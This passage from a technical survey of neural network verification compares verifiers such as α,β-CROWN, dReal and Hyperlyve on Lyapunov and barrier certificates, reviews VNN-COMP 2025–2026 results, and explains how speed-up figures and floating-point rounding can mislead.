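The verifier also has to choose which state variable to split. ReluVal's smear values would require bounds on second derivatives here, because the function already contains first derivatives. The tutorial's rule instead takes each variable's coefficient in the affine bound from the backward pass, multiplies its absolute value by the width of the variable's range, and splits the variable with the largest product. The tutorial recommends this rule over halving the widest range but notes that it isn't always better.

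### α,β-CROWN against dReal

Li and colleagues trained controllers together with Lyapunov functions, then compared dReal and α,β-CROWN on them. The last column shows dReal's time divided by α,β-CROWN's.

| System | State variables | α,β-CROWN, seconds | dReal, seconds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 3.94 | 39,265 | 9,966 |
| Double integrator | 2 | 3.00 | 359 | 120 |
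| Pendulum, large torque | 2 | 3.64 | 1,480 | 406 |
| Pendulum, small torque | 2 | 3.94 | 1,709 | 434 |
| Path tracking, large torque | 2 | 3.77 | 113.72 | 30 |
| Path tracking, small torque | 2 | 3.67 | 142.20 | 39 |
| Cartpole | 4 | 76,443 | no result | – |
| Quadrotor in a plane, invariance only | 6 | 209,504 | no result | – |

The abstract gives the speed-up as 40 to 10,000 times, but both path-tracking results fall below that range. The speed-up varies mainly because dReal's running time varies. α,β-CROWN took between 3 and 4 seconds on every two-dimensional system, and much of that was probably the start-up time of its Python library, which was also noticeable in the tests of Luna.

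Proof time rises steeply with the number of state variables. The cartpole, a pole balanced on a moving cart, has only two more variables than the pendulum, but its proof took 21 hours. The quadrotor proof took more than two days and establishes much less, because Li and colleagues checked only the thin band where V lies between 0.2 and 0.20001. This shows that paths starting in the set V ≤ 0.2 never leave it, but not that they approach the equilibrium.

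For the quadrotor's full region and two other six-dimensional systems, Li and colleagues relied on gradient-based searches, which found no counterexamples. For a twelve-dimensional quadrotor, longer searches still found violations, so they instead simulated over a million paths, all of which converged. They attribute the difficulty to the many products in ∇V·f, which linear relaxations bound poorly.

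### Barrier functions with smooth activations

Vertovec and colleagues verify control barrier functions in a similar way, using the linear Jacobian bounds described earlier. To bound the dynamics, they replace f on each piece of the state space with its tangent approximation at the centre, plus an interval that covers the error. They then relax the product of the gradient and the dynamics, and add the terms for the control input and αh. If the resulting affine lower bound is nonnegative throughout a piece, the barrier inequality holds there. Reversing all the bounds gives a test for counterexamples, and one violation is enough to reject the function.

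The method divides the state space into simplices (triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three) and splits each unsettled simplex along its longest edge. It uses simplices rather than boxes because the barrier inequality usually depends on several variables at once, which makes splits along a single axis less effective. Most of the splitting happens where the barrier function h is close to 0 or the two sides of the inequality are close to each other, and large simplices are enough elsewhere.

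The table shows their results for six networks with hyperbolic tangent activations. Both verifiers received the same trained networks.

| Neurons in each hidden layer | Linear bounds, seconds | Pieces examined | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1.66 | 1,432 | 635 seconds |
| 64, 64 | 5.83 | 3,554 | 1,820 seconds |
| 64, 64 | 25.37 | 25,446 | timeout |
| 128, 256, 128 | 144.68 | 9,142 | timeout |
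| 64, 64, 8 | 5.86 | 4,608 | not applicable |
| 64, 64 | 2,146.84 | 3,026,098 | not applicable |

On the two networks that both verifiers settled, linear bounds were 383 and 312 times as fast as dReal. The largest network needed fewer pieces than the third network, but each piece took about 16 times as long. The slowest proof was for a small network that needed three million pieces. So in these tests, the shape of the problem affected proof time at least as much as the size of the network did.

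Neither comparison measures how linear bounds perform against ReLU case splitting. The certificates use smooth functions, which have no phases to split, and dReal is a general solver for nonlinear formulas that has little in common with Marabou. Vertovec and colleagues also used different hardware for the two methods, computing their bounds in batches on an NVIDIA GTX 1060, a consumer GPU, while dReal runs on a CPU. Li and colleagues report neither their hardware nor dReal's tolerance, which can strongly affect its running time. A GPU alone may not explain such large speed-ups, but they combine the effects of the method, the software and the hardware.

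### Exact gradients for ReLU certificates

For a ReLU certificate, a verifier doesn't have to relax the gradient at all, because the gradient is constant on each activation region. Wayment, Yarbrough and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, use this fact to verify Lyapunov functions with a single hidden layer. Hyperlyve lists the activation regions inside a given box and then runs three tests:

1. Evaluate V at the equilibrium, where it must be 0.
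2. Evaluate V at every corner of every region. V is affine on a region, so its minimum is at a corner, and V is positive throughout the region if it is positive at all the corners. The equilibrium itself is exempt.
3. On each region, find the maximum of ∇V·f, which must be negative. Since ∇V is constant there, only f varies.

For the example function V, the regions are the four triangles. Their corners are the origin and the corners of the box, where V = 2, so V passes the first two tests.

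The third test depends on the dynamics. One of Hyperlyve's test systems is ẋ₁ = −x₁ + x₁x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₂ − x₁². In the right-hand triangle, ∇V·f is 2x₁(x₂ − 1), which a linear program can't maximise because it isn't linear. If the box extends to 0.9 in each direction, ∇V·f is negative in all four triangles except at the origin, so V is a Lyapunov function. V is no longer a Lyapunov function if the box extends to 4, because it increases at some points, such as (4, 3), where it rises at a rate of 16.

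The gradient is undefined on the boundaries between regions, and Wayment and colleagues apply the third test only to the interiors. Applying it to the edges of each region as well would cover the boundaries, because a path that leaves a boundary point moves into a neighbouring region or along its edge, where V is affine.

### Hyperlyve against α,β-CROWN

Wayment and colleagues compared Hyperlyve with α,β-CROWN on a machine with a 64-core CPU and an NVIDIA A100 GPU, and limited each network to two hours. The last column gives α,β-CROWN's time.

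| System | Neurons | State variables | Regions | Counterexamples found by Hyperlyve | Hyperlyve, seconds | α,β-CROWN, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative cubic | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 1.2 | 4.7 |
| Negative cubic | 6 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 3.7 | 11.8 |
| Negative cubic | 8 | 4 | 16 | 0 | 3.8 | 13.7 |
| Negative cubic | 10 | 5 | 32 | 0 | 4.3 | 18.1 |
| Negative cubic | 12 | 6 | 64 | 0 | 5.5 | 29.2 |
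| Negative cubic | 14 | 7 | 128 | 0 | 12.2 | 61.0 |
| Negative cubic | 16 | 8 | 256 | 0 | 17.6 | 130 |
| Negative cubic | 18 | 9 | 512 | 0 | 37.8 | 313 |
| Negative cubic | 20 | 10 | 1,024 | 0 | 115 | 740 |
| Bilinear oscillator | 10 | 2 | 54 | 20 | 1.8 | timeout |
| Bilinear oscillator | 10 | 2 | 55 | 0 | 2.0 | 9.8 |
| Coupled oscillators | 50 | 4 | 14,474 | 3 | 390 | timeout |
| Coupled oscillators | 80 | 4 | 1,021,050 | 574 | 1,426 | 1,458 |
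| Coupled oscillators | 80 | 4 | 876,655 | 0 | 1,519 | timeout |

Hyperlyve was faster every time, but by only 2% on one of the 80-neuron networks. On the cubic systems, it was about three to eight times as fast. These systems, with ẋᵢ = −xᵢ³, are easy to verify because each variable moves towards 0 independently of the others. The region counts also match those of the function |x₁| + |x₂| + …, which has one region for each combination of signs. If the test networks compute this function, these tests provide little evidence of how Hyperlyve handles trained networks.

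The coupled oscillators are a harder test. On the 50-neuron network, α,β-CROWN proved that V is positive and verified the decrease condition on seven of eight parts of the box. It then examined 136 million subproblems in the last part without proving or disproving the condition, while Hyperlyve found three counterexamples in 390 seconds.

The setup put α,β-CROWN at some disadvantage because it only accepts boxes. To exclude a region around the origin, Wayment and colleagues divided each verification into separate problems, 16 for a system with four variables. Hyperlyve can exclude that region within a single run.

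The number of regions limits Hyperlyve. By the formula Hanin and Rolnick give, a network with one hidden layer and four inputs can have up to 251,176 regions with 50 neurons and 1,666,981 with 80. The 80-neuron networks in the table have more than half of that maximum inside the box. Hyperlyve also can't yet handle deeper networks, where the region boundaries bend, or controllers that are themselves neural networks.

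### Is Hyperlyve sound?

Wayment and colleagues call Hyperlyve sound and complete. They use "complete" in an unusual sense, to mean that any network Hyperlyve rejects violates the conditions. The violation is easy to check at the reported counterexample.

The third test makes soundness more doubtful. Hyperlyve searches for the maximum of ∇V·f with SHGO, which samples points in the region and starts local searches from the promising ones. SHGO is certain to find the global maximum only as the sampling density approaches infinity. With finitely many samples, it can miss a narrow peak where ∇V·f is positive, and Hyperlyve would then report a false proof. Wayment and colleagues acknowledge that this makes soundness "asymptotic" and plan to replace SHGO with a formal method.

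Hyperlyve spent an average of 1.7 milliseconds per region on the largest network it verified, which leaves little time for dense sampling. A missed peak is still unlikely in these tests because the dynamics are simple polynomials that vary little within a small region. But a "verified" result from Hyperlyve is weaker evidence than one from α,β-CROWN, whose bounds cover every point apart from rounding errors.

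### Joining regions, gradients and linear bounds

Linear bounds could close this gap. On a region where ∇V is constant, a verifier only has to bound f, rather than a product of two uncertain quantities. For the bilinear oscillator and the example function V, take the part of the right-hand triangle where x₁ runs from 0.4 to 0.6 and x₂ from 0.1 to 0.3. The gradient there is exactly (2, 0), and x₁x₂ − x₁ is at most 0.18 − 0.4 = −0.22. This proves, without sampling, that ∇V·f is at most −0.44. Linear bounds on V could also rule out regions outside the level set before the verifier lists them.

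The closest candidates for such a combination are two earlier verifiers for ReLU barrier functions, *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) and *Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Symbolic Derivative Bounds Propagation* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2024). Vertovec and colleagues class both as branch-and-bound methods restricted to ReLU networks, whose gradients are easy to compute. The titles suggest that the first method uses exact gradients on each region and the second uses bounds on the derivative. That brief description doesn't establish that either method combines linear bounds, a list of activation regions and exact Jacobians. Vertovec and colleagues did not compare their own method's running time with that of either one, because their networks use the hyperbolic tangent.

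## Which approach suits which problem

The annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, is the broadest direct comparison of these methods, because the organisers run every tool themselves on the same queries. The results show which tools do well on which networks, but rarely why, since the tools differ in many ways at once.

### Rules and machines

An instance consists of one network, one property and one time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. Ladner and colleagues report that the regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances in 2026. The rules cap the total of a benchmark's time limits at six hours, which allows 116 seconds per instance on acasxu and 20 seconds on safenlp. Two benchmarks exceeded the cap. The organisers subtract each tool's start-up time and award no extra points for speed.

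Each team chooses from several Amazon cloud machines that cost the same. Ten of the 13 tools in 2026 used a machine with an NVIDIA A10G GPU and 32 virtual CPU cores. The other three used one with 64 virtual cores and no GPU.

The best tool on each benchmark scores 100, and the others score in proportion to their points. Every benchmark therefore has equal weight, whatever its size, and one of the 12 instances in cersyve counts 90 times as much as one of the 1,080 in safenlp.

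### Results in 2025 and 2026

α,β-CROWN won in both years. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, place NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. The table counts instances in the regular tracks. The 2025 figures are sums over the 16 benchmarks of that year.

| Tool | Proved, 2025 | Violated, 2025 | Proved, 2026 | Violated, 2026 | Score, 2026 |
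|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,493 | 1,082 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 2,344.0 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | 1,947 | 1,161 | 2,278.6 |
| PyRAT | 1,074 | 1,018 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 1,813.6 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,382 | 1,055 | 1,639 | 998 | 1,725.5 |
| CORA | 926 | 946 | 878 | 898 | 1,055.5 |
| Bright | – | – | 1,026 | 1,022 | 1,000.5 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 544 | 1,007 | 665.3 |
| nnenum | 810 | 786 | 683 | 695 | 489.3 |

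PyRAT and CORA propagate zonotopes, which are sets described by linear formulas in shared variables that each range from −1 to 1. Bright combines CROWN-style bounds with branch and bound. SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that tries a gradient-based attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN, and never splits the problem into cases. Vibecheck combines several kinds of bounds with a mixed-integer solver and a GPU search.

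NeuralSAT and nnenum are the entries closest to exact solvers. NeuralSAT learns clauses, and nnenum splits ReLUs and solves linear programs. The two approaches overlap, because NeuralSAT also relies on α-CROWN bounds, and α,β-CROWN uses a mixed-integer solver on some smaller networks. Marabou, which came second in 2023, did not enter in 2025 or 2026.

NeuralSAT placed fourth in 2026 because of one benchmark, safenlp, where it solved 963 instances but received 86 penalties that reduced its score to 0. Had it answered "unknown" on those 86, it would have scored 89 on the benchmark and finished about one point ahead of PyRAT overall. The organisers count wrong verdicts together with missing or invalid counterexamples, so these penalties don't necessarily mean false proofs. Another tool, Agate, received 955 penalties, and its developer attributes its poor result partly to a bug in the code that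 writes counterexamples.

The next table gives proved / violated instances for 12 of the 2026 benchmarks. A dash means the results list no entry for the tool.

| Benchmark | Inputs | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | nnenum | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| acasxu | 5 | 139 / 47 | 139 / 44 | 139 / 47 | 139 / 44 | 54 / 38 |
| tllverifybench | 2 | 20 / 12 | 20 / 12 | 20 / 12 | 3 / 11 | – |
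| linearizenn | 4 | 59 / 1 | 59 / 1 | 59 / 1 | 59 / 1 | 14 / 1 |
| safenlp | 30 | 418 / 662 | 390 / 573 | 387 / 660 | 262 / 579 | 161 / 662 |
| sat_relu | 2–100 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 39 / 50 | 3 / 28 | 31 / 34 |
| relusplitter | 5 to about 3,000 | 96 / 24 | 84 / 24 | 70 / 24 | – | 28 / 24 |
| malbeware | about 4,000 | 121 / 29 | 120 / 29 | 118 / 28 | 79 / 8 | 120 / 29 |
| cifar100 | 3,072 | 127 / 33 | 104 / 33 | 88 / 31 | – | 0 / 33 |
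| tinyimagenet | 9,408 | 139 / 38 | 100 / 36 | 75 / 35 | – | 0 / 35 |
| challenging_certified_training | images | 27 / 11 | 16 / 4 | 6 / 10 | – | 0 / 11 |
| ml4acopf | 22–402 | 62 / 6 | 45 / 3 | 34 / 6 | – | 17 / 0 |
| vit | 3,072 | 123 / 0 | 63 / 0 | 70 / 0 | – | – |

Solver-based tools proved properties that some bounding tools missed. On acasxu, nnenum proved all 139 true properties, while CORA proved 137 and Bright proved 133. On sat_relu, NeuralSAT proved all 50, while PyRAT proved 39. But neither NeuralSAT nor nnenum solved more instances than α,β-CROWN on any regular benchmark in either year.

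### True and violated properties

A simple attack is often enough to find a counterexample. Across the regular track, SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but it proved only 544 properties, 27% as many. The choice of verifier therefore matters much more when the property is true.

The α,β-CROWN team designed soundnessbench to contain counterexamples that gradient-based attacks tend to miss. In 2026, SuperSimple found none of them, NeuralSAT found 13, Vibecheck found 39, and α,β-CROWN found 45. α,β-CROWN may have had an advantage because its team designed the benchmark.

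### Loose bounds and unstable neurons

Comparing SuperSimple with α,β-CROWN also roughly shows where splitting helps. On malbeware, which classifies malware, SuperSimple proved 120 properties and α,β-CROWN 121, so bounds without splitting were nearly always enough. On acasxu the counts were 54 and 139, and on safenlp 161 and 418. SuperSimple's zeros on cifar100 and tinyimagenet are harder to interpret because it ran without a GPU.

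The relusplitter benchmark targets unstable neurons by rewriting networks so that stable neurons become unstable while each network still computes the same function. In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved all 120 instances, and NeuralSAT proved 12 fewer properties. In the larger 2025 version, α,β-CROWN solved 78% of the instances, PyRAT 35% and nnenum 11%. The published totals combine the original and rewritten networks, so they don't isolate the effect of the extra unstable neurons.

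Proving a property with almost no margin requires very tight bounds. The networks in sat_relu encode random 3-SAT formulas, much as in the hardness proof by Katz and colleagues. A counterexample must set every input to exactly 0 or 1 and make the second output at most 0, with no tolerance. PyRAT proved 9 of the 50 true properties in 2025 and 39 in 2026. NNV, which propagates sets described by linear inequalities, proved 2 in 2025 and none in 2026.

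### Input dimension and network size

Input splitting works best with few inputs. PyRAT splits inputs on small problems and splits neurons on larger ReLU networks. It solved every instance of acasxu and tllverifybench, which have five and two inputs respectively, but only 55% of tinyimagenet instances.

A property can be hard to prove even when the input dimension is small. The lsnc_relu benchmark checks Lyapunov conditions for a controller with six inputs and 275 parameters. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck were the only tools to prove any of its properties, and each proved 68 and found 12 violations.

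Parameter count is also a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Five tools solved all of tllverifybench, whose networks have up to 67 million parameters. The image classifier VGG16 has 138 million, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. PyRAT and nnenum had trouble with sat_relu, where some networks have only about 100 parameters.

The designer of the challenging_certified_training benchmark measured the effect of width more directly. He trained pairs of photograph classifiers, one wider than the other, and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 properties per network for up to 1,000 seconds each:

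| Images and largest pixel change | Timeouts, standard width | Timeouts, wide |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 6.58% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1.34% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 2.36% | 4.01% |

Verification timed out more often on the wider network in two of the three pairs and equally often in the third. It timed out less often with the larger pixel change, probably because the networks trained for that change are easier to bound and many of their properties are clearly false.

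Depth has no consistent effect either. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the sizes of the search trees that α,β-CROWN builds. The tree size was 163 for a two-layer digit classifier and 2,535 for a four-layer one. Among three photograph classifiers, however, the deep network had the smallest tree, at 366, compared with 896 for the base network and 877 for the wide one.

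### Logical conditions

Clause learning should help most when a query contains many either/or conditions. The best evidence is the 2025 experiment by Isac and colleagues, in which clause learning helped on queries that combined several activation patterns but not on queries with a single pattern.

The competition results add little evidence on whether learned clauses help. NeuralSAT solved all of sat_relu, which encodes pure logic, but so did α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and Bright. In 2026 the organisers introduced a specification format that can express conditions on several networks at once. On isomorphic_acasxu, one benchmark that uses this format, α,β-CROWN solved all 50 instances, PyRAT 40, Vibecheck 38 and CORA 32. NeuralSAT entered only the regular track, so these results don't show whether learned clauses would have helped.

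### Activation functions

Tools built around ReLU phases often can't run on networks that use other functions. Bright supports only ReLU, and nnenum has no results on dist_shift, ml4acopf or vit, three benchmarks with such networks. Linear bounds still apply to these networks but become less reliable. On ml4acopf, which models power grids with sigmoids and trigonometric functions, α,β-CROWN solved 68 of 69 instances. On vit, whose image classifiers use softmax and products of variables, it solved 123 of 200.

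The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vit properties, and no tool found a counterexample that would contradict them. The result may still be unreliable, because ACT received ten penalties on other benchmarks.

The sign function may be harder still. The networks in traffic_signs_recognition use it, and there α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples among 45 instances, while no tool proved a property in 2025 or 2026. The exact case splits that Amir and colleagues added to Marabou suit this function, but Marabou was not in the competition, so there is no direct comparison.

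### CPU and GPU

A CPU is enough for many small problems. nnenum ran without a GPU and still solved every instance of linearizenn and of collins_rul_cnn, an aircraft maintenance benchmark. It took 0.99 seconds on one acasxu instance, where α,β-CROWN took 2.37, but 61.5 seconds on another, where α,β-CROWN took 2.26. These times exclude start-up, which took 0.9 seconds for nnenum and 5.6 for α,β-CROWN, so nnenum's advantage on the first instance is larger in practice.

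GPUs help more when a search has many subproblems or a network has large layers. PyRAT ran on the CPU machine in 2025 and on the GPU machine in 2026. Its proofs on nn4sys, a benchmark of networks for computer systems, rose from 40 to 163 out of 194. Some of that gain may come from a year of development.

### How speed-up figures mislead

A single speed-up figure can leave out most of what happened in an experiment. This table shows invented run times for two verifiers, A and B, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query.

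| Query | A, seconds | B, seconds | A divided by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 4 | 900 | 3 | 300 |
| 5 | timeout | 500 | more than 2 |

B is slower on two queries, equal on one and faster on two. The same data support very different headlines:

| Way of calculating the speed-up | Result |
|---|---|
| Average of the ratios, with the timeout counted as 1,000 seconds | 61 |
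| Ratio of total times, without query 5 | 40 |
| Ratio of total times, with the timeout counted as 1,000 seconds | 3.7 |
| Geometric mean of the ratios, with the timeout counted as 1,000 seconds | 2.7 |
| Median ratio | 1 |

Query 4 accounts for nearly all of the two largest figures. The ratio of total times also depends on the time limit. It would be 97 if A really needed 50,000 seconds for query 5, and 1.7 if both verifiers had a limit of 100 seconds.

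Real comparisons have the same problem, as ReluVal's average speed-up of 200 and the widely varying speed-ups over dReal showed.

An old baseline also makes a new method look better. Reluplex dates from 2017, so a verifier that is hundreds of times faster on some queries may be ordinary today. Ren and colleagues instead compared their method with two recent verifiers. Their method splits several neurons at once to skip subproblems that the bounds are unlikely to settle. On 500 queries about digits and photographs, it reduced the average time by 17% to 30%, which is a more typical gain over a current tool.

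The ratio between two verifiers' running times can be meaningless if they ran under different settings. The proof-producing version of Marabou took an average of 2,204 seconds on ACAS Xu queries, roughly 1,000 times the two seconds or so that α,β-CROWN took on many instances in the same family. But Marabou was running on one CPU, without its symbolic bounds, and was recording a proof that α,β-CROWN doesn't produce.

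Counts of solved instances avoid some of these problems, but only if the answers are right. In 2025, NNV claimed proofs on 190 of the 200 cifar100 instances, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples on 29, so at least 19 of NNV's proofs conflicted with a counterexample. Kaulen and colleagues scored the competition twice, once with zero tolerance for numerical error in counterexamples and once with a small tolerance. The official ranking used zero tolerance, under which NNV received no penalties on cifar100 and placed first. With the small tolerance, it received 19 penalties and placed last.

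### How rounding can produce a false proof

Single precision, a common number format on GPUs, stores about seven significant digits, so neighbouring numbers just below 2 are about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ apart. The property N ≤ 2 − 10⁻⁸ is false for the running network, because N = 2 at (1, 0). But a verifier that stores the threshold in single precision rounds it to 2. Its search bounds every leaf by 2, and because 2 ≤ 2, it reports the property as proved.

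Rounding can cause a similar mistake in an exact solver. The query N ≥ 2 has solutions with both neurons active, such as (1, 0). The Farkas multipliers 1 and 2, applied to −2x₁ ≤ −2 and x₁ ≤ 1, give 0 ≤ 0, which is not a contradiction. If rounding in earlier pivots changes this to 0 ≤ −10⁻⁹, a solver without a tolerance discards the case and may report UNSAT. Solvers usually allow a tolerance to prevent this, but they may then accept a point that slightly violates the constraints.

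A wide margin does not always protect against rounding. Let

g(x) = ReLU(x + 10⁸) − 10⁸, for x between 0 and 1.

In exact arithmetic, g(x) = x, so the property g ≤ 0.5 is false. Near 10⁸, single-precision numbers are 8 apart, so x + 10⁸ rounds to 10⁸ for every x in the range. If a verifier bounds the hidden neuron first, it computes an output of exactly 0 and reports the property as proved. Running the network in single precision also gives 0, so the property holds for the program and testing would not reveal the error.

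This ambiguity also affects real counterexamples. Kaulen and colleagues saw some that violated a property on one machine but not on another.

The 2025 soundnessbench results suggest that false proofs occur. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for all 50 instances, but NeuralSAT claimed proofs for 12 of them and CORA for 18. The official scoring did not penalise these claims. The competition report counts 17 incorrect results overall for NeuralSAT and 20 for CORA, which are exactly the totals expected if all 30 proofs were wrong. False proofs can result from ordinary bugs as well as rounding. NNV also includes a method with only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain its result on cifar100.

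### Safe rounding or checkable proofs

One remedy is to round all bounds outwards, as ReluVal does. In the example with N ≤ 2 − 10⁻⁸, the verifier would also round the threshold down, to about 2 − 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. The leaf bound of 2 would then exceed the threshold, and the property would stay unproved. PyRAT's developers also claim floating-point soundness, but in 2026 they claimed it only for runs on a CPU. LeCates and Wu state that the guarantees of Luna and other leading verifiers hold only up to rounding error.

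The other remedy is to run the verifier without safe rounding and check its proof separately. A checker with exact arithmetic would reject the leaf whose certificate leads to 0 ≤ 0, however the solver had reached it. Recording proofs adds little to Marabou's running time, but the solver has to run without symbolic bounds or parallel search. A proof checker can also catch bugs in the search, which safe rounding doesn't address. Neither remedy guarantees that the program in use behaves like the exact function, as the example of g shows.

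Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs for UNSAT answers as a longer-term goal for the competition. Until then, the organisers can refute an UNSAT answer only if another tool finds a counterexample.

### Methods by type of problem

| Problem | Method to try first | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|
| Property that may be false | Gradient-based attack | SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples and α,β-CROWN 1,182 (Ladner and colleagues) |
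| True property with a comfortable margin | Linear bounds without splitting | SuperSimple proved 120 malbeware properties and α,β-CROWN 121 (Ladner and colleagues) |
| ReLU network with about five inputs | Bounds with input splitting | PyRAT solved all 186 acasxu instances (Ladner and colleagues) |
| ReLU image classifier | Linear bounds with ReLU splitting on a GPU | β-CROWN was about 10 to 450 times as fast as linear programs with the same splitting rule (Wang and colleagues) |
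| Many conditions on ReLU phases | Exact solver with clause learning | It beat the full Marabou on queries with several activation patterns (Isac and colleagues) |
| Series of increasingly strict queries | Exact solver that reuses conflicts | Reuse made checks of a docking controller 1.92 times as fast (Elsaleh and colleagues) |
| Whether an output always rises with an input | Linear bounds on the Jacobian | They proved this for working hours in 98% of cases, compared with 95% for RecurJac (Shi and colleagues) |
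| Barrier function with smooth activations | Linear bounds on the Jacobian, with input splitting | They were over 300 times as fast as dReal on both networks that the two methods settled (Vertovec and colleagues) |
| Lyapunov function with one hidden ReLU layer | Exact gradient on each activation region | Hyperlyve found three counterexamples in 390 seconds on a network where α,β-CROWN timed out (Wayment and colleagues) |
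| Proof that others must be able to check | Exact solver with certificates | Marabou's checker confirmed over 99.99% of the leaves in its ACAS Xu proofs (Wu and colleagues) |
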